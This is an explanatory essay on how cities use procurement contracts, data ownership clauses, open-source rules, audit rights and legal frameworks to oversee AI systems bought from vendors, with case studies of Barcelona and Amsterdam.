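# City procurement and data sovereignty as means of control over AI systems in use

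## How a city can use its contracts to control AI suppliers

Public procurement is the process by which a public body chooses, contracts and pays an outside supplier. Cities buy artificial intelligence through the same process as pencils and school buses, including chatbots that answer residents, cameras that read number plates, and models that select welfare claims for investigation. Few cities build such systems themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of staff in seven American cities, found that five had no capacity to develop AI in-house. A city without that capacity depends on the vendor, the company that sells or licenses the system, to explain and alter it.

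A contract lets a city turn its requests to a vendor into obligations. Barcelona, Amsterdam, Helsinki, Rotterdam, New York, Toronto, Hamburg and a group of American cities have tried to control the systems they use through contract terms, or through public rules that rely on such terms. Some mainly wanted a say over software that makes judgements about residents. Others cared more about data sovereignty, meaning a city's or its residents' control over who may hold, use and share the data produced in the city. These aims overlap less than one might expect, because a city can own every record a camera makes and still not know why the camera flags one car and not another.

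### From the stated need to renewal

Suppose a city wants cameras on its patrol cars to find illegally parked vehicles. A competitive purchase usually starts with a statement of need, in which officials write down what they want and what it may cost. At this stage, which gets little notice, the city may decide that it needs more wardens and no cameras. If it does want cameras, it can require that a warden confirm every fine, or that the software delete the plates of legally parked cars within the hour. The expected price matters too, because many cities set a purchase threshold, a sum below which staff may buy without competition or central review. In American cities, cheap AI tools often fall below it, and then most of the later stages don't happen.

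Next the city publishes a call for bids, which Americans usually call a request for proposals. It contains the requirements, the questions vendors must answer and the criteria for choosing a vendor. At this stage the city can ask what data the vendor trained the software on, how often it misreads a license plate, and who measured the error rate. The city can also make the written answers part of the contract, so that a false answer is a breach.

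Officials then score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, and then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Because the scores determine who wins, a vendor has no reason to compete on accuracy on the city's own streets unless the city awards points for it or makes it a minimum requirement.

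The contract sets out what the city and the vendor owe each other. It can settle who owns the images, how quickly the vendor must repair a fault, what the vendor pays if it doesn't, who bears the cost when a resident sues, and on what grounds the city may leave. Promises the vendor makes in a sales demonstration are hard to enforce unless they are in the contract. Agreeing terms in advance is particularly difficult with AI. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall, and some employees regretted the terms once harms had appeared.

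At delivery, the city can test the cameras and hold back part of the price until they perform as promised. That test would mostly be enough for a bus or a bridge, but AI software keeps changing after the sale, and the version running in October may perform differently from the one that passed in March. So the city also needs notice of updates and a right to test again.

Renewal is the last stage, and the city should have the most bargaining power then because the vendor wants another term. That power is often weakened by lock-in, a dependence on the vendor that makes it hard to leave even when the vendor performs badly. The cameras may store their records in a format no competitor can read, or the wardens may have forgotten how to work without them. The city can also wait a long time for renewal. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists,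 2026) reports that some American state contracts for AI run for a decade or more. One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the use of a system on a fixed date unless the city makes a new decision to keep it. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) includes such clauses in a set of purchasing rules for AI in public space, along with rules on disclosure, audit access and data handling.

### Five means of control

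Cities have put most of their hopes in five devices. They do rather different jobs.

A data ownership clause gives the city the rights to data collected or created under the contract. With it, the parking authority should be able to stop the vendor from selling the plate records, run its own analysis of who gets fined, and hand the archive to a new vendor when the contract ends. Such clauses are common. All seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had their own standard terms for technology contracts, which could include city ownership of the data.

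An open-source mandate requires a city to buy or build software whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. The city or its critics could then inspect the camera software, and a second company could take over its maintenance, so the mandate is aimed at both secrecy and lock-in. But it was designed for ordinary software. If a city receives the code of a system that learned from examples but not the numerical parameters produced by its training, it lacks much of what determines the system's behaviour.

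An algorithm register is a public list describing the algorithmic systems a government uses. It is supposed to let residents, journalists and councillors find out which systems, such as cameras, are in use and what they are for. It also obliges officials to find this out themselves, which helps in a large administration. The vendor holds much of the information that a useful entry would contain, so the contract needs to require the vendor to provide it.

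A data trust is an independent body that decides who may use a pool of data and has duties to the people the data is about. If a trust held the plate records, neither the vendor nor the parking department could decide alone to share them with an insurer or the police. The trust is meant to protect residents from both the city and the vendor, which the other four devices do to a lesser extent.

An audit right requires the vendor to let the city, or someone the city appoints, check compliance. The auditor might run test images through the camera or compare a sample of fines with the original photographs. Of the five, this right gives a city the most direct way to check whether a system does what the vendor promised.

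None of these measures includes a penalty. An auditor's report or a register entry can show that something is wrong, but to put pressure on the vendor, the city still has to rely on older parts of the contract, such as the right to withhold payment or to terminate.

### The four steps of oversight

A city achieves oversight when it knows what a system does, can demand and enforce changes, and either gets those changes or withdraws the system. The parking cameras show how a city can complete some of these steps but not the rest.

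Suppose the cameras start to fine disabled drivers who have a permit behind the windscreen. Complaints lead the city to suspect a problem, but to confirm it, the city needs the records of fines and appeals, and probably an audit. The audit finds that the software reads the number plate but does not check the windscreen for a permit.

The city then has to be able to demand a repair. It can do so if the contract obliges the vendor to correct wrongful fines within thirty days. But if the contract only promises accurate reading of plates, the vendor can reply that the cameras work perfectly and offer permit recognition for an extra charge.

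If the contract does cover the fault but the vendor lets the thirty days pass, enforcement depends on what the city is willing to do. It can stop the monthly payments or threaten to leave. The vendor may reasonably doubt that threat if the parking budget relies on camera income and no other company can use the archive.

The system has changed only when the vendor has installed new software and permit holders no longer receive fines, or when the city has removed the cameras from its cars. A council resolution or a letter announcing a repair is not enough.

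Whether a real case shows that a contract gave the city control depends partly on why the AI system changed. Systems also change for reasons unrelated to the contract, for example because a court forbids them, press coverage embarrasses the mayor or the money runs out. These changes may be just as good for residents, but they are poor evidence that contracts give a city control.

### Why cities turn to contracts

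The simplest reason for a city to use its contracts is that it can rarely regulate AI companies. It usually cannot set rules for how a software firm in another country trains its products, and in many places it cannot do so even for a local firm. As a customer, it can set conditions without that power, and vendors that dislike them can decline to bid. The Federation of American Scientists argues that, for American states, contract language meets relatively little political resistance and can bring concrete benefits without new AI legislation.

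The conditions in a city's contract bind only the vendor that signs it, and only for that purchase. They do not cover a camera that a private landlord installs, or software that officials use without a negotiated contract.

A more ambitious argument is that a large buyer can change a whole market. Governments have long used their spending to favour minority-owned firms or greener products, and Johnson and colleagues find the same hope in the writing on AI procurement, where reformers expect public buyers to "change markets". Once a vendor has built an audit log for one customer, it can offer the log to others at little extra cost, and competitors without one start to lose bids.

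A city's share of a vendor's sales is a better guide to its bargaining power than the total that public buyers spend. Procurement amounts to about 14 per cent of the European Union's GDP, and local and regional authorities manage nearly 45 per cent of it, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *EU public procurement reform must simplify rules*. But that total covers everything public bodies buy, including roads and hospital meals, and is split among thousands of separate buyers. Cities are nearly the whole market for parking-enforcement cameras, but they make up so little of the market for general-purpose chatbots that a vendor will probably hold a single city to its standard terms.

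Buyers can also change a market only if many of them ask for much the same thing, and there is little sign of that in American state contracts. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These counts do not measure how strong the few relevant provisions were, and cities may do better than states.

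### Legal limits in the European Union

The law limits what a European city can demand in its contracts. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) governs contracts above set values. The European Commission (2025) estimates that the EU's procurement rules cover up to a quarter of public spending, or about €616 billion a year. National law governs the rest.

Above those values, a city must treat bidders equally, and its conditions must be linked to the subject-matter of the contract, meaning what the city is buying. Article 67 defines this link broadly. A criterion qualifies if it relates to the product or service in any respect and at any stage of its life cycle, including how the vendor produces it, even if the production method makes no difference to the finished product. Our invented city could therefore award points for how the vendor gathered the images that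 trained the parking software. It would have a much weaker legal case for asking the vendor to stop selling face recognition to foreign police forces, since those sales have no bearing on parking cameras. This also limits the market-moving argument, because a European city can use a contract to improve the product it buys but not to reform the company's conduct in general.

Article 67 also requires that the criteria for choosing a bid allow effective competition and do not leave the city with unrestricted freedom. The city must publish the weight of each criterion in advance, or the criteria's order of importance where weighting is impossible. It must be able to check what bidders tell it, and must do so where it has doubts. This last duty is demanding for AI. For example, giving twenty points for "fairness" is risky unless the city has also said how it will measure fairness.

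Article 70 requires the same link for the conditions under which the vendor performs the contract, and the city must announce those conditions in the call for bids or the accompanying documents. A city can therefore include an audit right, but it must do so before it knows which vendor will win.

Adding a condition after the contract is signed is harder. Article 72 of the EU procurement directive requires a new competition for a substantial change to a signed contract, which includes any new condition that might have attracted other bidders or led to a different winner. Exceptions include small changes and circumstances that a diligent buyer could not foresee. The most useful exception for AI covers changes that the original documents provided for in "clear, precise and unequivocal review clauses". A city that expects its cameras to receive new software every few months can use these clauses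 to require notice and a new test for each update, and to reserve the right to refuse it.

The directive gives less help to a city that wants to end a contract. Article 73 guarantees that a city can terminate in three situations, all of which concern defects in the award or an unlawful change to the contract, not harm to residents. National law may offer more grounds, but a city that wants to be sure it can switch off a harmful system should include harm to residents as a ground for termination in the contract.

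On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace the 2014 directives and apply directly in every member state. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30 per cent of a bid's score, and buyers would have more room to negotiate with bidders, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*. Both changes would help a city that cares how an AI system behaves, because a low price would win less often and officials could discuss terms before committing.

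The link to the subject-matter seems likely to remain. It appears in a European Commission draft that leaked in July 2026, and Bestek's *Inside the Leaked Act's Performance Rules* (2026) found no major changes in that draft to the rules on carrying out contracts. The draft lists "major technological developments" among the unforeseen circumstances that can justify a substantial change without a new competition, which is relevant to AI contracts. It also forbids buyers from using such changes to make up for a vendor's poor performance.

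The proposal gives only limited support to free and open-source software. In *Public Procurement Act* (2026), the FSFE, a European association that campaigns for free software, welcomes the proposal's recognition of such software as a way to pursue innovation, but objects that the proposal goes no further. The FSFE wants the rights to use, study, share and improve software to guide all public software purchases.

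The proposed rules will not help cities soon, because Parliament and Council still have to negotiate the text. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* estimates that this can take up to two years. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, the new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force. European cities may well be buying AI under the 2014 directive until about 2030.

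### Legal limits in the United States

The most immediate constraint on an American city is its state, which grants the city its powers. The state legislature can override most city council decisions, often including the city's purchasing rules.

Federal law gives a US city more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker. Courts read the Constitution as forbidding states and cities to pass laws that discriminate against commerce from other states, but they relax that rule when a government is itself a participant in the market. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed Boston to require that city residents make up at least half the workforce on construction projects the city funded. But in 1986 it struck down a Wisconsin law that barred state purchases from firms that had repeatedly violated federal labour law, because the state was using its spending to punish conduct, which the court treated as regulation.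 Much as in Europe, conditions on the work a city pays for are fairly safe from legal challenge, but conditions on how the company behaves elsewhere are not.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and a later attempt to pass a similar measure in a defence bill also failed (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). After both efforts failed, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directs officials to draft a federal law that would override them. However, the draft must not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on a few subjects,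 including "State government procurement and use of AI".

The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that states remain entirely free to set purchasing standards for the AI their police use. That is probably the right reading of the policy, but the order's exception for state purchasing is narrower than it sounds. It mentions state governments but not cities. It limits only what officials may recommend, and the order's sections on lawsuits and federal funding contain no similar exception. It also does not bind Congress, which could pass a law without it. The President unveiled a national legislative framework in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

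City contracts have another protection that does not depend on the exception. The order targets state laws, and a clause that a vendor has signed in return for payment is not a law. A city ordinance that required such clauses in every AI purchase would be somewhat more open to challenge, and the city would have to argue that it was only deciding how to spend its own money.

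## Barcelona's data clauses and open-source rule

Ada Colau, a housing activist who had never held public office, became mayor of Barcelona in 2015. The city was already known as a "smart city", one that uses sensors, networks and data to run its services. Colau's government made Francesca Bria commissioner for technology and digital innovation. In *Building Digital Cities from the Ground Up Based Around Data Sovereignty*, Bria (2019) writes that big technology vendors had been the main promoters of the smart city programme and that it amounted to privatising critical infrastructure. *A new data deal*, by Monge, Barns and colleagues including Bria, makes the milder criticism that the city had concentrated on attracting commercial platforms.

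Bria objected that the city had started with connectivity and sensors and only later asked what problem they should solve. Colau's government wanted to start from its own priorities, such as housing, the energy transition and public space, and then buy technology to serve them. Bria also objected to the city's dependence on its vendors. Her essay *The right to the (digital) city*, published in Barcelona City Council's magazine, compares urban sensors and algorithms to a utility that powers everything else, and warns that cities are losing control of it.

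On 6 October 2016 she presented a plan for 2017 to 2020 subtitled "Transition towards technological sovereignty". Her team used "technological sovereignty" to mean a city's power to decide about the technology it uses and its ability to maintain and develop that technology to suit its needs. Data sovereignty is a different aim, which concerns the records rather than the programs that read them.

The break with the previous government was less complete than Bria's account suggests. That government had already started Sentilo, a platform that collects readings from the city's sensors, as open-source software. Bria's team later listed it among the projects that met the new standards.

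### What the 2017 guides asked of buyers

In September 2017 the team published two guides for officials who buy technology. The *Barcelona City Council technological sovereignty guide* (Bria, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2017) covered code and data formats. The *Barcelona City Council ICT Public Procurement Guide* (Bria, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2017) covered how the city runs its technology tenders.

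The rule on code gave preference to free software, with a narrow exception. If the city's libraries wanted a new loan system, for example, officials first had to search at least four public collections of software for something they could reuse. They could choose a closed product only if no open one met the requirements and neither adapting an open one nor building a new one was viable. They then had to justify the choice in a report that estimated the cost of a new system, identified the functions the libraries would lose without the closed product, and proposed ways to limit lock-in.

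The written procedure is demanding, but officials could declare an option unviable for technical reasons, for lack of resources, or because waiting would prevent the project from succeeding. A department with a deadline can usually cite one of these reasons. Bria's team wanted a committee of free-software experts to help judge such claims, but the city had not yet set it up in September 2017.

The provisions against lock-in were better. Buyers often specify a vendor's product because it works with something they already bought from the same vendor, and each such purchase makes the next one harder to avoid. Bria and colleagues ruled in the sovereignty guide that compatibility with an earlier closed purchase is generally not an acceptable reason to specify a product. They also told officials to compare bids by total cost over a system's life, including the cost of leaving it, which adds a lot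 to the total for a low-priced product that stores its records in a proprietary format.

Under Spanish law, a firm that writes software especially for a public body must transfer its rights in the new code to that body, unless the tender documents provide otherwise. Barcelona therefore stood to own its custom software even without a guide. Bria's team added a plan to publish the code, so that other cities could reuse it and a second firm could take over the maintenance.

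The wording was strictest on formats, where open standards were mandatory. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement without paying for patents or other rights. Every tender had to name the standard and its version or, where none existed, describe the interfaces and formats in enough detail for any competent firm to work with them. City data would then stay usable whatever program the city bought next. Systems already in operation were exempt if the city had no plan to replace them, and these often have the worst lock-in.

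The guides contain much less on data. Bria and colleagues asked buyers to protect confidentiality, publish data openly by default and treat residents ethically at every stage, from collection to sharing. Bria later wrote that the procurement guide specifies clauses "mandating public ownership of data", but the body of the guide contains no such clause. It refers buyers to an annex of criteria and conditions "that can be added" to a tender. The sovereignty guide from the same month still lists drafting standard clauses as a job for the Municipal Institute of Information Technology (IMI), the city's IT department.

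It is also unclear whose sovereignty the clauses were meant to serve. The procurement guide's glossary defines data sovereignty as the power of a person or organisation over information that someone else holds about them. By that definition, a clause that moves residents' records from a company to city hall gives residents no sovereignty unless they also get a say over what city hall does with the records. Barcelona City Council's *Government measure concerning ethical management and accountable data* addressed the city's role in May 2018 by setting out who in the administration would be responsible for data, under a new Municipal Data Office.

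Bria's team also wanted to help small suppliers and to direct more of the city's technology spending to local firms. The city's contracts came to about €600 million a year, almost a quarter of its budget. Officials were to consult the market before writing a tender, publish their purchasing plans early and cut the paperwork. The guide also recommends framework agreements, in which a city selects one or more firms once and then places many orders with them on the same terms. This is odd for a city that wants new suppliers, because the guide's own glossary warns that these agreements can close a market and make it easier for the approved firms to collude.

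### How far the guides bound the city

Departments could use a condition from the procurement guide in a tender as a minimum requirement, a scoring criterion or a performance condition. A minimum requirement excluded bidders that could not meet it. With a scoring criterion, a vendor could ignore the preference for open source, lose some points and still win on price. Only a performance condition obliged the winner to do anything during the contract. The guide let each department choose among the three and set no penalty for omitting the conditions altogether.

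The technology guides also lacked the legal backing that the city gave its guides on social and environmental procurement. A mayoral decree of 24 April 2017 incorporated those guides but referred only to possible later measures on other subjects. The formal basis for the technology rules was a code of practice that the city government attached to a policy measure in October 2017. Such a measure commits the government that issues it and is much easier to drop than an ordinance.

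The data clauses and open-source rule also had limited reach. The sovereignty guide applied to new projects within the city's digital transformation plan, and the IMI would pay for the move to free software and set its pace. This gradual approach was sensible because a city can't replace all its software at once, but it meant that in 2017 the rules governed a small and growing part of what the city ran, and extending them depended on the IMI's budget.

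So officials had to follow the guides about as strictly as their superiors wanted. Vendors had to meet a condition in the guides only if an official had copied it into a contract, so the contracts are better evidence than the guides.

### The Vodafone contract

Bria's most prominent example is the city's telecoms contract with Vodafone. By her 2019 account, the company had to give city hall machine-readable data every month and encrypt it to protect residents' privacy. Previously, Bria writes, the city's suppliers "just took all the data and used it for their own benefit". Lewin (2018), in *Barcelona's Robin Hood of data*, reported that Vodafone collected the data from the public and that the city would publish it in anonymous form on its open data portal. Bria told Lewin that the company had resisted for over a year.

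Both accounts rely on Bria's statements, and the official notices for the city's telecoms contracts don't settle the matter. The agreement in force in 2018 probably came from a tender the city announced in July 2016 in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio del Ayuntamiento de Barcelona por el que se convoca la licitación* (2016). The tender covered telecoms services for the council and its associated bodies, at about €30 million before tax, for two years, extendable by two more. Bids were due on 2 August 2016, two months before Bria presented her plan and a year before the guides, so the clause can hardly have come from them.

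A year of resistance also suggests that the city was negotiating with a company that already had the contract. This is a weak position for a buyer, because the vendor faces no competitor until the next tender and the EU procurement directive restricts substantial changes to a signed contract. The city's best leverage may have been that it could refuse the extension.

The contract notice describes telecoms for the council itself, so it is unclear whether the data clause also covered Vodafone's private customers. The council's own service produces records of calls to and from municipal offices and of traffic on the council's connections. A clause limited to those records would be ordinary and reasonable. Data on where private customers go would be far more useful to a transport planner, but Vodafone collects it under its contracts with those customers, and the council's contract does not obviously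 produce it. If the clause did cover that data, the city had won a remarkable concession but had also taken on very sensitive records. Encryption protects such records on their way to city hall but not once the city publishes them, and movement data is hard to make anonymous because few people share the same daily route.

It is also unclear what the city did with the deliveries. In November 2018 it was still planning to publish the data on the portal. When Bria described the contract a year later, she did not say which records arrived each month or which decision they had changed. The city's data office employed more than thirty people with skills in statistics, data science and machine learning who could have used the records.

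Vodafone kept bidding for the city's telecoms contracts. The city announced its next telecoms agreement in November 2020 in TED, the EU's journal of public tenders (*Acuerdo Marco relativo a la designación de las empresas*, 2020), and the results appeared there later (*Acuerdo Marco relativo a la designación de las empresas*, 2022). Vodafone won three of the five lots, worth about €25 million, and Telefónica won the other two. Neither notice mentions a data clause, but one may still have applied, because the 2020 notice leaves all performance conditions to the tender specifications. If the specifications did keep the clause, the result is mildly encouraging, because a large vendor accepted the condition twice and the city still received two or three bids for each lot that Vodafone won.

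The first four lots drew twelve bids in total, none of them from a small or medium-sized company. Telecoms is admittedly a hard market for small firms to enter.

On the most generous reading, Barcelona demanded data from a vendor and got it. The contract involved no AI system for the city to understand or correct, so the clause is evidence about data sovereignty but provides very little evidence about oversight of software that makes judgements about residents.

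### Open-source spending and Decidim

Bria's best-known figure for the open-source mandate is that 80 per cent of the city's IT budget went to free and open-source technology by 2019. The figure is hard to interpret because Bria gives no breakdown. Free software carries no licence fee, so a city that "invests" in it mostly pays people to write, adapt and support it, and the percentage depends on which of those payments it includes.

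The 80 per cent figure looks too high as a share of the whole IT budget, which would normally include telephone lines, laptops, hosting and support for old systems. Very little of that is free software, and the 2016 telecoms agreement alone was worth €30 million. The figure is quite believable as a share of what the city spent on developing new software, and it would fit the sovereignty guide, which applied to new projects. It would also be a smaller achievement, because a city can make all its new software open source and still depend on an old closed system to collect its taxes.

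Decidim is more convincing evidence than the percentage. The platform, whose name is Catalan for "we decide", lets residents propose, debate and vote on policies. The city used it to draw up the government's programme, and Bria reports that over 70 per cent of the proposals came directly from citizens. She also reports that over 400,000 people took part, online and in assemblies. That would be about a quarter of the city's population, including children, and she does not explain how the city counted them.

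Decidim works, and other governments use it. Helsinki has run its participatory budget on it, and the European Union used it for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation that ended in 2022. DECODE, an EU project on residents' control of their own data, used it for one of its Barcelona pilots. Anyone who suspects that the platform hides unpopular proposals can read the code that sorts them. If Barcelona dislikes how a feature works, it can pay any competent developer to change it.

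Decidim does better on the steps of oversight than anything else the city bought or built in these years. The city knows what the software does and can change it without anyone's permission. But the city commissioned the software and kept the rights, so it never faced the hard part of oversight, which is making an unwilling vendor repair its own product. Decidim is also ordinary software, in which programmers wrote every rule. It is a good argument for building software in the open where a city has the staff and money, but it doesn't help much with a product that a city can only buy.

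### Munich's return to Windows

In the sovereignty guide, Bria and colleagues cite Munich as a well-known example of a public administration that had moved to free software. Munich decided in 2003 to move its staff from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, and by the end of 2013 about 15,000 of its computers ran the city's own version. But the example was awkward by September 2017, because the city council had voted that February to prepare a return to Windows. The council confirmed the decision in November.

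People still disagree about the reason. Critics of the Linux project pointed to programs that would not run and documents that other offices could not open properly. Its defenders blamed the way the city had split its IT staff among departments, and noted that the mayor elected in 2014 had never liked the project. Both explanations are probably partly right. In 2020 a new coalition promised to prefer open-source software again where technically and financially possible.

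Munich's free licence protected it only from a vendor withdrawing the software or raising its price, so a new majority that no longer wanted to pay for the upkeep could still end the policy. Barcelona started with new projects and set no deadline for the rest. This gradual approach was less vulnerable to opposition from office staff, but it was also easier to abandon quietly, because a city can stop applying a preference in its tenders without a vote.

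### What open code reveals about an AI model

The sovereignty guide describes public access to source code as a guarantee of transparency for sensitive systems, and gives electronic voting and tax calculation as examples. This is right for tax calculation, because programmers write the legal rates into the code and a tax adviser who reads it can find a mistake. But when a system learns from examples, the code mostly describes how it learns and handles its inputs. What it has learned is in its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

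Suppose a city buys a model that ranks applications for emergency housing by urgency, and the vendor publishes only the code. The city can see which fields of the application form the model uses, including whether it uses an applicant's postcode or nationality. It can also see how the program treats a blank answer and what score puts a family on the urgent list. Some faults are in these parts of the code. But the city can't see whether a postcode raises or lowers the score, or by how much, because that depends on the weights.

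If the city also has the weights, it can run the model itself. In a simple model with a dozen inputs, it may be able to read the influence of each input directly from the weights. This is mostly hopeless for a large neural network, which can have billions of weights, so the city learns more from tests. It can run a few thousand old applications through the model, change only the postcode and see whether the ranking changes. It can also freeze the version it tested, so that the same model ranks families.

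Even then, the city may not know why the model behaves as it does. Perhaps it learned from ten years of decisions in which officials gave single men too little priority. The training data would show this, and the city would need that data, or something like it, to train a corrected model from scratch. But applications for emergency housing are full of medical and financial details, so even a willing vendor could not publish them. Having an auditor examine the records in confidence is better than releasing them under an open licence.

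A city can lose these protections if the model runs on the vendor's servers. It cannot check from the published code whether that code produced a given ranking, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. If the vendor closes the service, the city keeps its licence to study the program but can no longer use it. A city that runs the model on its own machines avoids these problems, but it needs the machines and people who know how to operate them.

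Bria and colleagues use the definition of open source from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that sets the standard for open licences. None of its ten conditions mentions weights or training data. In October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which requires the code, the weights and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. A city that copied Barcelona's 2017 rule today would need to add at least those requirements and a right to test the version in use.

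The Spanish rule on the transfer of rights wouldn't fill the gap. It covers what a firm develops under the contract, but an AI vendor has usually trained its model at its own expense before the city calls for bids. At most, the city might claim rights to the adjustments the vendor makes for it. Amsterdam took a different approach and wrote standard contract terms specifically for algorithms.

### Barcelona's protocol for algorithmic systems

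Barcelona adopted its own rules for AI after Bria's tenure. Barcelona City Council's *Estratègia municipal d'algoritmes i dades per a l'impuls ètic* (2021) committed the city to respect residents' digital rights in any AI it deployed from then on, alone or with others. The commitment covered automated decisions that affect residents and AI that helps officials design and monitor policies, but not systems the city already ran.

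The same strategy called for a protocol, which the Barcelona City Council published in its municipal gazette in December 2022. The protocol was meant to give all departments one method for buying algorithmic systems and for accepting pilot projects. Including pilots is important because vendors often offer cities free trials, which may involve no tender, scoring or negotiated contract. Staff already rely on the tool by the time anyone proposes to pay for it.

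According to Barcelona City Council's *Protocol for incorporating artificial intelligence into all municipal services*, the rules apply to any algorithmic system the council promotes, so a department can't avoid them by building a tool itself. CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre for international affairs, explains in *Barcelona approves an internal protocol to introduce AI into municipal services* that officials first rate a system's risk on a scale from minimal or limited to unacceptable. The safeguards then depend on that rating and on the system's stage, from the public tender through its introduction to its dismantling.

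This suits AI much better than the 2017 guides do. An open-source preference applies equally to a chatbot for library opening hours and a model that ranks families for housing, while a risk scale lets officials focus on the housing model. The procedure for dismantling systems is also unusual and welcome, since cities tend to improvise the removal of systems whose launch they planned.

There are two reasons for caution about the protocol's risk categories. They come from the European Commission's proposal for an AI law, and the final law of 2024 added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. They also start from a system's intended use, which makes them awkward to apply to a tool that staff can use for almost anything.

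The other reason is that the protocol directs only city officials. Like the 2017 guides, it creates no duty for a vendor until an official puts its requirements into a contract. The best evidence that it works would be a tender that officials rewrote because of the risk rating, or a system they removed, and the city's announcement of the protocol naturally contains neither. Until there is such a case, Barcelona deserves credit for a good procedure for finding out what a system does and deciding what to demand, but it is still unclear whether the city can enforce those demands.

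### After the elections of 2019 and 2023

Calzada and Almirall (2019), researchers outside the city government, asked in *Barcelona's grassroots-led urban experimentation* whether Bria's "data commons" policy, which treats city data as a shared resource, would survive that year's local elections. Colau stayed on as mayor, now in coalition with the Socialists, whose leader, Jaume Collboni, replaced her in 2023.

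Barcelona kept using the language of sovereignty after the first of these elections. In January 2021 the city announced a new data centre, at a cost of €9.9 million over three years. Outside companies had housed its virtual data centre until then. ESMARTCITY (2021) reported that under the new contract the city would own the infrastructure and contractors would manage it, and that the city wanted to end its dependence on a single provider. This is a rather modest form of sovereignty, because the city would still rely on contractors to run the equipment and its less critical services would still be housed in the winning bidder's building. But a city that owns its servers can change the firm that runs them without moving its data.

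Meanwhile, the city's emphasis had started to shift. Its main subject in 2017 was free software, which helps keep vendors replaceable. The later documents are more concerned with what a system does to people, whoever supplies it. The algorithm strategy of April 2021, from the office of the commissioner for digital innovation, electronic administration and good government, has ethics in its title and includes residents' digital rights among its aims. The shift is probably an improvement for the oversight of AI, but a city that neglects lock-in may later have no practical way to drop a system, even with good reasons to.

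It is hard to say how much of the original programme reached everyday purchasing. The fullest academic assessment, by Monge and colleagues, examines how the city tried to regain access to its data and what difficulties it met. A version was later published in the journal *Urban Studies*. But the researchers interviewed people who had designed and carried out the programme, and one of the four authors had led it. The paper is valuable on the city's aims and difficulties, but it can't replace an independent count of how many contracts contained a data clause and how many vendors complied.

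Collboni's government has continued to address the subject. In March 2026 it published Barcelona City Council's *Estratègia per a l'adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), a plan with actions up to 2028. The IMI, which was to carry out the 2017 guides, helped to write it. The institution that would have to apply any purchasing rule is therefore still in place after both changes, which may matter more than whether a slogan has survived.

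Vodafone and Telefónica signed four-year telecoms contracts with Barcelona in October 2021 and April 2022. These were due to end in October 2025 and April 2026, unless the city extended them in the public interest. The specifications for any contracts that replace them should show more directly whether Barcelona still asks a telecoms company for its data every month.

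## Amsterdam's standard contract terms for algorithms

By 2019 expert groups, companies and governments had published many sets of principles for trustworthy AI. Nearly all called for transparency, but they rarely specified what a vendor should hand over or to whom. Amsterdam, which already used algorithms to check parking and handle residents' reports, began turning the principles into contract terms late that year. Dutch and foreign experts, including lawyers, procurement specialists, developers and suppliers, helped write them, according to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, an article that invited other governments to adopt the terms. Involving suppliers was sensible because terms that no vendor will sign are useless. It probably also explains why the terms treat trade secrets so carefully.

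Amsterdam's draft exists in two nearly identical versions. *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI* supplements the city's general purchasing terms, whose Dutch abbreviation is "AI", and *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT* supplements its terms for buying IT. On 1 July 2025 Bergen op Zoom, a town of about 70,000 people in the south of the Netherlands, finalised its own version, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*. It keeps most of Amsterdam's wording but differs on a few points.

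### Which systems and data the terms cover

Both texts define an algorithmic application as software that automatically makes predictions, takes decisions or gives advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. This definition covers a simple points table in a program as well as a neural network. That seems right, since a points table can also treat a resident unfairly.

Article 1 limits the terms to software the city uses in certain ways. They apply if the software helps the city take or prepare decisions that significantly affect residents, visitors or local organisations, or if it supports enforcement or fraud investigations. They also apply to software used in decisions about the city's own staff. Software that predicts when a bridge needs painting would not normally be covered.

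The terms were written for systems like Amsterdam's parking-enforcement cars. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how software reads number plates from the cars' cameras and checks them against a national parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, a parking inspector looks at four photographs for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading. The inspector works for the company that runs the system for the city, so the same vendor provides both the software and the human check on it. The city therefore needs to know how the inspectors work as well as how the software does.

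Article 2 covers the quality of the data behind the system. The vendor must follow a reasoned approach that prevents bias and errors as far as reasonably possible. A vendor that developed the product before the contract guarantees that it has already done this. But the article regulates the vendor's method, and even a careful method can produce a biased model.

Under article 3, the city owns the data it supplies and any data the vendor creates or collects under the contract. When the city first asks, the vendor must destroy the data or hand it over in a common file format that the city chooses. The city pays a reasonable fee for any conversion, but the vendor may not withhold the data over a fee dispute.

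The data clause, however, doesn't mention the model that a vendor trains or improves with the city's data. A city could get all its records back while the vendor kept the resulting model.

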